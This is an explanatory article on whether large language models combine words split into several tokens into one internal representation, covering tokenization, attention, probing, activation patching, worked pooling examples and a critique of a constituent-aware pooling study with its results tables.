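# Do large language models form unified representations of multi-token concepts, or disperse them across tokens and layers?

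## How a language model handles a word split into several tokens

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. A separate program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer words, many names and nearly all phrases are split into two or more. A multi-token concept is a word, name or phrase that has one meaning but consists of more than one token. Researchers disagree about whether the model combines information from these tokens into one representation of the concept or leaves it spread across the tokens and many stages of processing.

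The disagreement matters most in interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computation. To find out or change what a model represents about the Space Needle, researchers have to know which internal quantities to look at. The disagreement also bears on some odd failures, such as one reported in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026). Given the word "advanced" split into "advance" and "d", a model predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word.

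### From text to vectors

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding or a variant of it, which builds the vocabulary once, before the model is trained. The procedure starts from single characters or bytes, merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) explains that frequent words therefore stay whole while rare ones are split, and gives the example of "unhappiness", which may become "un", "h" and "appiness".

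Tokenizers split words by frequency, not meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) provides the running example. The tokenizer of Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023 used in much of this research, splits "northeastern" into `_n`, `ort`, `he` and `astern`, where the underscore marks a preceding space. None of these tokens means "north" or "east", and two spell unrelated English words. Capitalization can also change the split, as "Hawaii" takes two tokens and "hawaii" takes four. The split can also vary between models, since Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Llama-3 has one of 128,000.

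Suppose the input is "The storm hit the northeastern". The model looks up each token's embedding vector, a list of numbers, in a table called the embedding matrix. In Llama-2-7B, each vector has 4,096 entries. At this stage, the token `he` in "northeastern" has the same vector it would have in any other word containing that token, and nothing in the vectors of the word's four tokens connects them.

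### What the layers do

Llama-2-7B then passes the vectors through 32 layers. Like most current language models, it is a decoder-only transformer, and it keeps one running vector for each token's position in the sequence. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added at that position so far. Information added by one layer stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components cancel information by reading it and adding its negative.

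Every layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, the head compares the query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of each position $j$ it may read, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

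$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d'}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $d'$ is the length of the head's short vectors, and the matrix $W_O$ converts the average back to full length before the layer adds it to the stream at position $i$. If a head at `astern` gives most of its weight to `he`, the stream at `astern` receives a transformed copy of part of the stream at `he`.

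The MLP is a small feedforward network that works on one position at a time. It can transform what attention has brought to `astern`, but it cannot bring in information from other positions. Combining four tokens into one word therefore needs attention at some point.

To interpret a word split into several tokens, a model must use the earlier tokens as well as the current one. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model without any layers could only predict the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" from "Barack". It would make the same prediction after `astern` whether that token ended "northeastern" or was the whole word in "the wind was astern".

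Before attention or the MLP uses a vector, the model normalises it. GPT-2, an earlier open model from OpenAI, uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scaling and shift; Llama models use a simpler variant that only divides by the vector's overall size and applies a learned scaling. *Weight Patching* (2026) writes the attention step of a layer $l$ as

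$$Z'_l = Z_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l\big(\mathrm{Norm}(Z_{l-1})\big),$$

where $Z_{l-1}$ holds the streams of all positions after the previous layer. The MLP step has the same form. In this arrangement the attention block works from a normalised copy while the stream itself keeps its size. A vector of twice the length looks practically the same to the next block, though whatever the block adds will then turn its direction less. (Older models of the BERT type normalise the stream itself.)

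After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position, here `astern`, once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A good model would give "coast" a high probability. The program picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

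The model uses the same calculation to predict the next token at every position, and training uses all of these predictions. The vector at `he` has to support a prediction of `astern`, and the vector at `astern` has to support a prediction of "coast". Each vector therefore has to represent the text so far and help predict the next token, and near the end of the network it mainly does the latter. A word that is easy to read from a middle layer may be hard to read from the last one simply because of this shift towards predicting the next token.

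### Why the last token comes first

The sum in the attention formula runs only over positions $j \le i$ because a causal mask sets the weight on every later position to zero. Without the mask, training on next-token prediction would be pointless, since each position could copy the answer from the next position.

Because of the causal mask, the vector at `_n` in "northeastern" depends only on `_n` and the text before it, at every layer. The vector at `ort` can depend on two tokens of the word, the vector at `he` on three, and only the vector at `astern` on all four. The last token is therefore the first position where the model can represent the whole word having seen all of it. BERT and other encoder models have no such mask, so every position can depend on the entire text, and findings about where these models represent a word do not directly apply to models with a causal mask.

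In an example from Feucht and colleagues, a model cannot attach facts about Seattle to "Space" until "Needle" has appeared, because the text might have gone on to "Space Jam" or "Space Station". They add that a model may identify a concept early when the context or the opening tokens leave little doubt. For example, the Eiffel Tower is a safe guess after `_The`, `_E` and `iff`. The representation at the earlier position is then an inference from incomplete evidence, and it will be wrong if the text continues differently.

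The causal mask determines where a complete representation can first exist, but it does not force the model to build one there. Positions after "northeastern" can attend to all four of its tokens, so the model could in principle leave the information spread across those tokens and have later positions retrieve it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes that only the final position of the input has access to every token, and that the next-token prediction comes from that position.

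### How the model represents order

The attention scores described above depend only on the contents of two vectors. In the first layer, then, `he` one place back and `he` thirty places back would receive the same score, and the model could not tell the pieces of this word from the same pieces elsewhere. Models need some positional encoding, and there are two common kinds. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each absolute position and adds it to the token's embedding at the start; Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, write the input at position $i$ as $x_i = e_i + p_i$, with $e_i$ for the token and $p_i$ for the place. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use rotary encoding instead. They rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position just before comparing them. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, then

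$$(R_i q_i)\cdot(R_j k_j) = q_i \cdot (R_{j-i}\, k_j),$$

and the score depends on the distance between the two tokens, whatever their absolute places. A head can then learn "attend to the token just before this one" as a single rule that holds anywhere in the text. In GPT-2 it has to work out from two absolute positions that they are neighbours. The two schemes also differ in what the residual stream contains. GPT-2 mixes position into the stream from the outset, whereas rotary encodings act inside attention and never enter it, as *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) describes for the model GPT-J. An experimenter who averages the vectors of several tokens in GPT-2 therefore averages their positions too.

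### Two ways of looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's internal vectors, without changing the model. The common linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$ from a vector $h$, where the researcher fits $W$ and $b$ on examples and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to predict the previous token from the vector at one position. Given the vector at `astern` in some layer, such a probe should predict `he`. If it succeeds on text outside its training data, the vector contains information about the previous token that a linear classifier can extract.

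A probe's success means little without a comparison. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes extracted a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. It also describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who gave probes shuffled labels that only memorisation could reproduce and found that the more complex probes did well on those too. When a probe fails, the information may be absent, or it may be there in a form that the probe is too simple to use.

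Even a sound probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. The researcher trains the probe separately, after the model is finished, and the test doesn't involve the model's later layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a vector can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step reads.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, measured the gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses. They trained tiny transformers, with two layers of one head each, to close nested brackets correctly. A probe could read from the residual stream how many brackets were open, yet deleting the directions that carried this count did not reduce the models' accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket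 to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by 1.4. Further tests suggested that the models do use the count to help steer attention. They do not know whether the result holds in larger models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements in a language model into component features. Features chosen by taking into account how active they were changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as those that best matched the probe's direction.

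To learn what the model uses, researchers have to intervene in its computation. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, copy one internal vector from the first run into the second, and see what changes. Busigin and Pinter did this with two words that Llama-2-7B normally receives as single tokens. They split "poor" into `po` and `or`, and "error" into `err` and `or`, so that both inputs ended in the same token. They then copied the output of a single early attention layer at `or` in the "poor" run to the same place in the "error" run. Near the end of the network, the vector at `or` in the "error" run resembled the model's representation of "poor". Because the final token was the same in both runs, the copied vector must have carried the information that distinguished the two words, and later layers must have used it. The test shows that this vector is enough to redirect the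 computation, but not whether the model needs it. Researchers test that by deleting the vector or overwriting it.

Researchers have used both kinds of tool on multi-token concepts and reached conflicting conclusions. In *Interpreting token compositionality in LLMs*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2024) used a method they call constituent-aware pooling, which merges the vectors of each word or phrase into one. They concluded from the loss of accuracy that "no specific layer integrates tokens into unified semantic representations". Their later paper, *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* (2026), describes composition as distributed across the network's layers. Kaplan and colleagues hold that models combine the pieces of a word into a coherent whole at its last token, mainly in the early and middle layers. Busigin and Pinter place most of this combining in the first 6 to 30% of layers.

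## What counts as a unified or a fragmented representation

Aljaafari et al. and Kaplan et al. may both be right, because they tested different claims. Saying that a model forms a unified representation of "northeastern" or "Space Needle" may mean any of five things.

| Claim | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| Readable | A decoder can identify the concept from the vector at one position and one layer. |
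| Sufficient | The model's later computation needs only that vector, so removing the vectors of the concept's other tokens would leave the output unchanged. |
| Poolable | Replacing the vectors of the concept's tokens by a single merged vector leaves the output unchanged. |
| Localised | One identifiable layer completes the representation. |
| Constituent-aligned | The groups of tokens that the model combines are the words and phrases that a linguist would recognise. |

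A representation can be fragmented in one of these senses and unified in the others. Most of the claims also depend on the model's task. A model may need only the meaning of "northeastern" to predict the next word, but it needs the spelling to answer how many letters the word has.

### Reading a concept and relying on it

The vector at the last token of a name often contains enough information to reconstruct the name, but models do much better when they can also attend to the name's other tokens. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) extracted the vector at a name's last token and gave it to the same model without any other text. They trained only one extra input vector, which prompts the model to write out the name. The median name in their data had three tokens, and the best models reproduced up to 65% of names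 exactly. The same procedure on random three-token sequences reached only 9% in Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, so the result for names doesn't come just from a general ability to recall preceding tokens.

When Phi-2 also had access to the original sentence, it reproduced 93% of the names, compared with 64% from the vector alone. Morand and colleagues explain that a model can use attention to find the name in the sentence and copy it, so it does not have to store every token at the last position. They conclude that models generally do not store a whole name there. The last-token vector alone is therefore often, but not always, enough to write out a name.

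The vector may still be sufficient for other tasks. The experiment counted only exact matches with the original text, so a model that wrote "New York City" when the text had "NYC" would have failed despite naming the right city. Many of the actual failures were close in meaning to the correct name. A vector can identify a thing without preserving how it was spelled, and most later computation about New York probably doesn't depend on the spelling.

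Researchers often work with only the last token of an entity's mention. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) cites several earlier studies for the view that information about the entity is concentrated there, and therefore reports its results for that token. But concentration at the last token doesn't make that token sufficient. Even if "Needle" held nine tenths of the information about the Space Needle, later layers could still be retrieving the rest from "Space".

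A vector that holds information about one concept may also hold information about others, and it may not sit at any of the concept's own tokens. *Slot Machines* (2026) gave the model Qwen3-32B prompts that described eight characters in four sentences each. Each description implied one trait, such as patience or bravery. The study used probes to look for the traits at different positions and reports that a single position can represent several of the characters. In preliminary analyses, full stops held information about current and past traits more robustly than random tokens did. If a full stop can hold the traits of several characters, "one representation per concept" cannot mean that each concept has its own vector.

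Information about a concept can also be present at several positions because the model has copied it. If both "Needle" and the comma after it contain everything the model needs about the Space Needle, the concept has two complete representations, and removing either one does no harm. A concept is instead dispersed across positions when parts of the information remain in the vectors of different tokens and the model uses them from there. A probe that finds something about the concept at five positions does not distinguish copying from dispersion.

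### A small pooling example

Researchers usually pool a concept's tokens by taking the mean, sum or element-wise maximum of their vectors, or by keeping only the last vector. Aljaafari and colleagues reason that if a model has formed a stable representation of a word or phrase by some layer, pooling its tokens there should preserve the model's performance, because the tokens of one unit depend strongly on each other in context and therefore share much of their information. By this reasoning, a large loss of accuracy would show that no stable representation had formed.

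This inference can fail even in a model with two tokens and three-dimensional vectors. Let the vector at the first token be $h_1 = (0, 2, 0)$ and the vector at the last token be $h_2 = (2, 0, 0)$, and let the first axis represent the concept. A later component, the concept reader, normalises its input vector and detects the concept if the cosine between that vector and the first axis is at least 0.8. Without pooling, its input is $h_2$, which lies along the first axis, so the cosine is 1.

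The mean of the two vectors is $(1, 1, 0)$ and their sum is $(2, 2, 0)$. Both point in the same direction, and both score

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.71,$$

which is below the threshold. The element-wise maximum, $(2, 2, 0)$, fails too. Stretching or shrinking the pooled vector would not help, because the reader only uses its direction.

If the first token's vector is shortened to $h_1 = (0, 1, 0)$ and the last token's vector stays the same, the mean becomes $(1, 0.5, 0)$, which scores 0.89 and passes. The representation of the concept and the concept reader are the same in both cases. Only the amount of other material at the first token differs, so the result of pooling depends on that material as well as on the concept.

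For a first token of length $a$ along the second axis, the score is $2/\sqrt{4 + a^2}$, and pooling succeeds as long as $a$ is at most 1.5. Pooling is harder with more tokens. If three earlier tokens each have length 1 and are at right angles to one another and to the concept, the score falls to $2/\sqrt{7}$, or about 0.76, and pooling fails, although it would succeed with any one of them alone. A four-token word such as "northeastern" could therefore fail where a two-token word passes, even though both words are perfectly readable at the last token.

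Pooling by keeping only the last vector avoids this problem but can lose information about earlier tokens. Suppose the model also has a first-token reader, which identifies the first token by comparing the second and third entries of the vector it receives. The first token's vector lies along the second axis if the token is "air" and along the third if it is "sea". Last-token pooling leaves $(2, 0, 0)$ for both "airport" and "seaport", so the reader can't distinguish them, whereas the mean preserves the difference.

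| First token | Pooling | Pooled vector | Concept reader | First-token reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 0) | Mean | (1, 1, 0) | Fails (0.71) | Works |
| (0, 2, 0) | Last token | (2, 0, 0) | Works (1.00) | Fails |
| (0, 1, 0) | Mean | (1, 0.5, 0) | Works (0.89) | Works |
| (0, 1, 0) | Last token | (2, 0, 0) | Works (1.00) | Fails |

Last-token pooling tests almost directly whether the last token's vector is sufficient, because it deletes the other tokens' vectors. It also shortens the sequence, which can disturb a model for unrelated reasons. A failure shows that the model needed something from the deleted vectors, but not necessarily something that was part of the concept's meaning.

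Pooling can also succeed when no single token represents the concept. Let the two vectors be $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, -1, 0)$. Each scores 0.71 alone and fails, while their mean, $(1, 0, 0)$, scores 1. If the concept reader already averages the two positions, pooling them beforehand does not change the result, so a pooling experiment would show no loss of accuracy even though the concept is dispersed across positions.

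Measurements on real models show a similar gap between merging tokens and reading the concept they form. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) uses a "lens", a method that estimates how a change to an internal vector affects the model's final layer on average. The lens gives every token in the vocabulary a direction in the model's internal space. The paper takes 500 words that each of five models normally receives as a single token and splits each word into two tokens, for example "airport" into "air" and "port". Among the directions of the 500 original words, the correct word's direction was closest to the mean of its two fragments' directions in 23.4 to 66.8% of cases, depending on the model. In Gemma-3-12B, the mean identified the correct word less often than the first fragment's direction alone, which did so in 29.0% of cases.

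The models combined the fragments far better than this average did. Gong and colleagues put the two fragments into a prompt, followed by the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris". They took vectors at positions in that sentence, subtracted what those positions normally contain, and computed a weighted average. This average identified the original word in 98.0 to 99.8% of cases, so averaging itself did not cause the earlier failure. The difference is that the model had computed these vectors after processing both fragments, whereas the earlier average used directions that belong to each fragment in isolation.

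The lens experiment averages one fixed direction per token, which makes it different from the kind of pooling test that Aljaafari and colleagues ran. Gong and colleagues point out that such an average is the same for "black hole" and "hole black". In a running model, the vector at "hole" depends on whether "black" came before it, so the average of the actual vectors can preserve some of the order. Morand and colleagues found that models were better at writing out a name from the average of all its token vectors than from the last token's vector alone. An average can therefore be a better source for a decoder and still disrupt a model whose later layers use the separate vectors.

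### Positions and layers

A representation can be dispersed across tokens, across layers, or both, though Aljaafari and colleagues mention the two together when they describe information "fragmented across tokens and layers". A representation is dispersed across tokens if its information is spread over several token positions at a given layer. It is dispersed across layers if the model builds or changes it over many layers and it is not complete at any one of them.

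Two imaginary models could represent the four tokens of "northeastern" differently. In the first, attention brings information about `he` to the last token, `astern`, in layer 2, and information about `ort` and `_n` in layers 5 and 9. Later layers refine the meaning until layer 20, and from then on the model uses only the vector at `astern`. This representation is dispersed across layers because it forms gradually, but it ends up at one position. In the second model, the vectors of all four tokens form by layer 2 and hardly change afterwards, and later positions attend to all four to retrieve the word's meaning. This representation stays dispersed across positions, although it is complete after one early layer.

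Pooling at a single layer cannot distinguish these two models. Pooling at layer 3, for example, would damage the word in the gradual model because attention has not yet copied information from the positions of `ort` and `_n`, and in the other model because later positions use four separate vectors. Comparing several layers helps more, since last-token pooling after layer 20 should do little damage in the gradual model but should still damage the word in the other. If the vectors are pooled by mean or sum, the comparison again depends on whatever else the earlier tokens contain.

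The claim that a representation is localised is also the easiest of the five to refute, and refuting it shows relatively little. One would expect a gradual build-up from the residual stream, and later layers may still add related facts after the model has identified a word. Whether the representation was already complete by then depends on whether those facts count as part of it. Averaging over many words can also hide localisation. If a single layer completes each word, but it is layer 4 for half of the words and layer 12 for the other half, the averaged results will show no single layer at which composition happens.

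### Whose units?

Aljaafari and colleagues use a parser, a program that divides a sentence into grammatical constituents such as noun phrases, to decide which tokens to pool. They acknowledge that the parser's divisions may not match the model's. They consider a mismatch informative, because pooling tokens along syntactic lines should reduce performance only slightly if the model has human-like syntax in identifiable places.

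A model could do poorly on this test even if it combines tokens thoroughly, because it may group them differently than a parser does. In "the old Space Needle", a parser may mark all four words as one noun phrase, while the model might represent the landmark completely at "Needle" and store the information that it is old elsewhere. Pooling the entire phrase would then mix "the" and "old" into the landmark's vector and could degrade it, even though the model had unified the name. Models may also treat frequent word sequences as units where grammar does not. The next word after "as a matter of" is so predictable that a model could well represent the whole expression at once, while a parser would divide it into nested phrases.

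Alignment does not guarantee that pooling will work. Even if a model built exactly one representation for every noun phrase, at its last token, the toy example would still apply to each phrase, and averaging over the phrase's tokens could fail because of what the other tokens contain.

### How one vector can contain several parts

If a model combines four tokens into one vector, that vector may contain nothing that resembles any of the four. Philosophers and cognitive scientists worked through this problem in the late 1980s, after Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected that neural networks lack representations with compositional structure. Van Gelder (1989) replied in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* that a representation can be composed of parts in two ways.

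In concatenative composition, a complex expression literally contains its parts. The formula "(P&Q)" has a "P" and a "Q" in it, which anyone can point to. Functional composition requires only that there are general and reliable procedures for building the complex expression from its parts and for taking it apart again. As an example, van Gelder uses Gödel numbering, a way of coding logical formulas as whole numbers. If the sign for "not" has the number 3 and "P" has the number 5, the formula "not P" receives the number

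$$2^3 \cdot 3^5 = 1944.$$

Factorising 1944 into 2³ × 3⁵ recovers the exponents 3 and 5, and with them the two parts, but neither digit appears in "1944". Van Gelder summarises the point as "representations of structure need not be structured representations". He also cites a network by Jordan Pollack that stored sequences as patterns of activity over a layer of units. The network could recover the elements in the right order, but careful analysis of the patterns found no feature that could count as one of the elements.

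A row of separate token vectors resembles concatenative composition, at least in the first layers, before attention has mixed them. A vector at `astern` that combines all four tokens could be functionally composed, in which case the lack of a recognisable piece of `he` in it would not be evidence that the model had failed to combine the tokens.

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, worked out a functional scheme mathematically. He describes a structure as a set of fillers, its elements, each in a role, such as "first word" or "second word". Every filler has a vector $f_i$ and every role a vector $r_i$. The tensor product $f_i \otimes r_i$ is the table of all products of an entry of $f_i$ with an entry of $r_i$, and the representation of the structure is the sum of these tables:

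$$T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i .$$

For "black hole", let "black" be $(1, 2)$ and "hole" be $(3, 1)$, and let the roles "first word" and "second word" be $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Then

$$T = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\otimes\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\otimes\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

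Written out in a row, this is the single vector $(4, -2, 3, 1)$. Every entry mixes both words, so changing any entry would affect both. Both words can still be recovered exactly, since multiplying $T$ by $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ gives $(1, 2)$, the vector for "black", and multiplying it by $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ gives $(3, 1)$, the vector for "hole". The reversed phrase "hole black" produces a different vector, $(4, 2, 3, -1)$. Adding the two word vectors would have given $(4, 3)$ for both phrases.

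Smolensky proves that this recovery, which he calls unbinding, is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If the role vectors are not at right angles, a network needs specially computed unbinding vectors for exact recovery. Using the role vectors themselves mixes the fillers together. For example, with roles of equal length whose directions have a cosine of 0.6, an attempt to read "black" returns "black" plus 0.6 times "hole". Two-dimensional role vectors can keep only two roles perfectly separate, and the representation gradually becomes less accurate as more roles are added.

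Plain summing is the special case in which every role has the same vector $r$, because then

$$\sum_i f_i \otimes r = \Big(\sum_i f_i\Big) \otimes r,$$

and the fillers are no longer separable by role. A model that keeps its token vectors at different positions distinguishes them by place, much as older networks did with a separate bank of units for each slot of a structure. Pooling by sum removes this distinction, except for whatever information about order the vectors already contain. When the model itself gathers tokens at one position, it doesn't have to add them up in this way. An attention head multiplies whatever it copies by its own matrices, which could act as a role label and keep the copied token apart from the one already there.

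*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) uses tensor products to approximate the internal vectors of language models, and shows how such structure can escape notice. In its simplest illustration, A, B and C are numbered 1, 2 and 3, so the pair "CA" is the vector $(3, 1)$, in which both letters are easy to see. A linear transformation can stretch and rotate the space until the numbers look arbitrary, but the pairs keep their systematic arrangement, and a network can easily undo the transformation.

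For the same reason, a concept that takes up many dimensions of one vector is not fragmented in any of the senses above. Smolensky calls a representation distributed if it is a pattern over many units, each of which helps represent many things. His example is NETtalk, an early network that learned to pronounce English text and represented each speech sound by a combination of features such as "front" and "tensed". In a language model, a concept may involve all 4,096 entries of the vector at `astern`. A later layer can access all of them at once by attending to `astern`, but if the information is divided between `he` and `astern`, attention has to collect it from both.

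Rotating the first two axes of the toy example by 45 degrees changes the concept's direction from $(1, 0, 0)$ to about $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$ and the last token's vector from $(2, 0, 0)$ to about $(1.41, 1.41, 0)$. The concept now occupies two dimensions instead of one, but all the angles stay the same. So the last token still scores 1, and the mean with the longer first token still scores 0.71.

Only the element-wise maximum gives a different result. The first token's vector, formerly $(0, 2, 0)$, is now about $(-1.41, 1.41, 0)$, so the maximum of the two vectors equals the last token's vector, and its score rises from 0.71 to 1. The model's information about the concept is the same in both versions, so the result of this form of pooling depends partly on which coordinates the model uses.

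## The pooling test and what it measured

The claim that language models leave concepts fragmented rests largely on one experiment. Aljaafari and colleagues apply constituent-aware pooling (CAP) partway through a model's layers, let the model finish, and count how many of its correct answers remain correct.

### The procedure

First, they work out which tokens belong together. For words, they reverse the tokenizer's mapping to find the tokens that spell each word. For phrases, they run the Benepar parser and match each grammatical unit to its tokens. Both methods produce a list of spans $(s_1, e_1), \dots, (s_n, e_n)$, where $s_i$ and $e_i$ are the positions of the $i$-th unit's first and last tokens.

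Next, they choose a layer $m$ and replace the vectors in each span by a single vector. If $X[t]$ is the vector at position $t$, the four pooling rules are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Sum:}\quad & \sum_{t=s_i}^{e_i} X[t] \\
\text{Mean:}\quad & \frac{1}{e_i - s_i + 1} \sum_{t=s_i}^{e_i} X[t] \\
\text{Maximum:}\quad & \max_{t \in [s_i, e_i]} X[t] \\
\text{Last token:}\quad & X[e_i].
\end{aligned}
$$

The maximum applies to each entry of the vectors separately. Every unit ends up with one vector, so a unit of four tokens gives up three positions and a single-token word gives up none. A sequence of $K$ vectors shrinks to

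$$G = K - \sum_{i=1}^{n} (e_i - s_i).$$

Layer $m+1$ receives these $G$ vectors, and the rest of the model runs as usual. From there on, no position can attend to the separate tokens of a pooled unit, but other positions keep any information they copied from those tokens in earlier layers. Pooling at a late layer may therefore do little harm simply because later positions already contain the necessary information.

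Take the sentence "The storm hit the northeastern coast", and suppose that "northeastern" has the four tokens `_n`, `ort`, `he` and `astern`, as in Llama-2, while every other word has one. The sentence then has nine tokens. At the word level, the only span longer than one token runs from position 5 to position 8, so

$$G = 9 - (8 - 5) = 6.$$

If the vectors had only two entries, the four tokens might have the vectors $(1, 0)$, $(0, 2)$, $(3, -1)$ and $(2, 1)$. Their sum is $(6, 2)$, their mean is $(1.5, 0.5)$ and their maximum is $(3, 2)$, while last-token pooling keeps $(2, 1)$. The maximum takes its first entry from `he` and its second from `ort`, so it may be unlike any vector the model normally produces at a single position. The sum is four times the mean and points in the same direction, so after normalisation the next block receives practically the same input from either.

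Pooling phrases shrinks the sentence much more. A parser can cut it at several levels, and the default level in the paper consists of the immediate children of the parse tree's root. For this sentence those would be "The storm" and "hit the northeastern coast". The spans are then $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 9)$, and

$$G = 9 - (1 + 6) = 2.$$

The model would have to predict the next word from a single vector that stands for seven tokens.

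Pooling also changes token positions. After word-level pooling, "coast" moves from ninth to sixth place. In GPT-2, its vector still contains the learned embedding for ninth place. In a model with rotary encoding, later layers would treat "coast" as two places after "the" instead of five. Aljaafari and colleagues expect models with rotary encoding to be less affected, but they did not find that GPT-2 was affected much more than the other models. They list the change in positions as a possible contributor to the losses.

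They can apply the same operation to other parts of a layer, such as the outputs of attention and the MLP, or even the attention scores. For one head, the scores form a grid with a row for each position that reads and a column for each position that it reads from. Under the sum rule, the pooled score between units $i$ and $j$ is

$$\sum_{t=s_i}^{e_i} \sum_{t'=s_j}^{e_j} A[t, t'],$$

where $A[t, t']$ is the score that position $t$ gives to position $t'$. In the example, the grid shrinks from nine by nine to six by six. If the scores are the final weights, the weight of "coast" on "northeastern" becomes the total of its weights on the four tokens, which makes sense. But the row for "northeastern" becomes the sum of four rows that each add up to one, so it adds up to four. The code that Aljaafari and colleagues released has settings for the component to pool and for the layer at which pooling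 starts. Their accuracy tables give one figure for each layer and pooling rule, without separating the components.

The phrase-level test also depends on the parser, Benepar. On samples of 1,000 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which includes parse trees, Benepar reproduced the reference trees with 95.6% precision and recall at its default level. Aljaafari and colleagues argue that it should do about as well on their own material, since both sets of text consist of ordinary declarative sentences. That seems optimistic, because many dictionary definitions are fragments, such as "lacking embellishment or ornamentation", and the prompts break off mid-sentence.

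### Models and tasks

The published paper reports results for eight decoder-only models: GPT-2 with 124 and 774 million parameters, Gemma with 2 billion, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion, and Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion. Because the models have between 12 and 36 layers, Aljaafari and colleagues express depth as a percentage and report the effect of pooling at 1, 25, 75 and 100%. In Llama3-8B, these are roughly layers 1, 8, 24 and 32, the last layer.

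The material comes from WordNet, a database that groups English words into more than 117,000 sets of synonyms, each with a definition and links to more general terms, called hypernyms. The correct answer is a term in one task, a synonym in another and a hypernym in the third.

| Task | Prompt | Example input | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | The definition, then "is called a" | "A domesticated carnivorous mammal that typically has a long snout …" | dog |
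| Synonym | The word, then "is a synonym of" | happy | joyful |
| Hypernym | The word, then "is a type of" | cat | animal |

Aljaafari and colleagues wanted tasks in which the answer depends strictly on the input and takes as few tokens as possible. They kept only examples whose answer is a single token for the model in question, so multi-token concepts appear in the input but never in the answer. This filter also makes the test sets differ between models. GPT-2 has 11,948 definitions, while Gemma, which has a larger vocabulary, has 24,831.

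An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected token exactly. A model that answers "glad" for "happy" gets no credit when the dataset has "joyful". This probably explains much of the models' low accuracy even without pooling, which ranges from 2.6% for the smallest GPT-2 on synonyms to 25.2% for Llama3-8B on definitions. After training on the tasks, the highest accuracy is 32.0%, for Qwen2.5-3B on hypernyms.

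Aljaafari and colleagues discard every example that a model got wrong and apply pooling only to the rest. Accuracy on the remaining examples starts at 100%, and the accuracy drop is

$$\Delta A = A_o - A_c,$$

where $A_o$ is the accuracy before pooling and $A_c$ the accuracy after it. A drop of 25 points therefore means that the model lost one in four of the answers it had got right. Going by the baseline accuracies, Llama3-8B kept about 3,800 definitions, 1,000 synonyms and 4,900 hypernyms, while the smallest GPT-2 kept only about 200 synonyms.

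This selection ensures that the model could do the task to begin with, but it also means that pooling can only lower the score. Suppose an intervention randomly changed the model's answers on close calls, making as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. Accuracy on the full test set would not change, but the accuracy drop would include all the losses and none of the gains.

### Results for words

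When Aljaafari and colleagues applied mean pooling to words, Llama3-8B's accuracy fell far less on definitions than on the other two tasks. The table gives these drops in percentage points, along with the drop on definitions under last-token pooling.

| Task and pooling rule | 1% depth | 25% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions, mean | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Synonyms, mean | 99.9 | 83.5 | 50.6 | 10.0 |
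| Hypernyms, mean | 100.0 | 77.0 | 24.4 | 4.5 |
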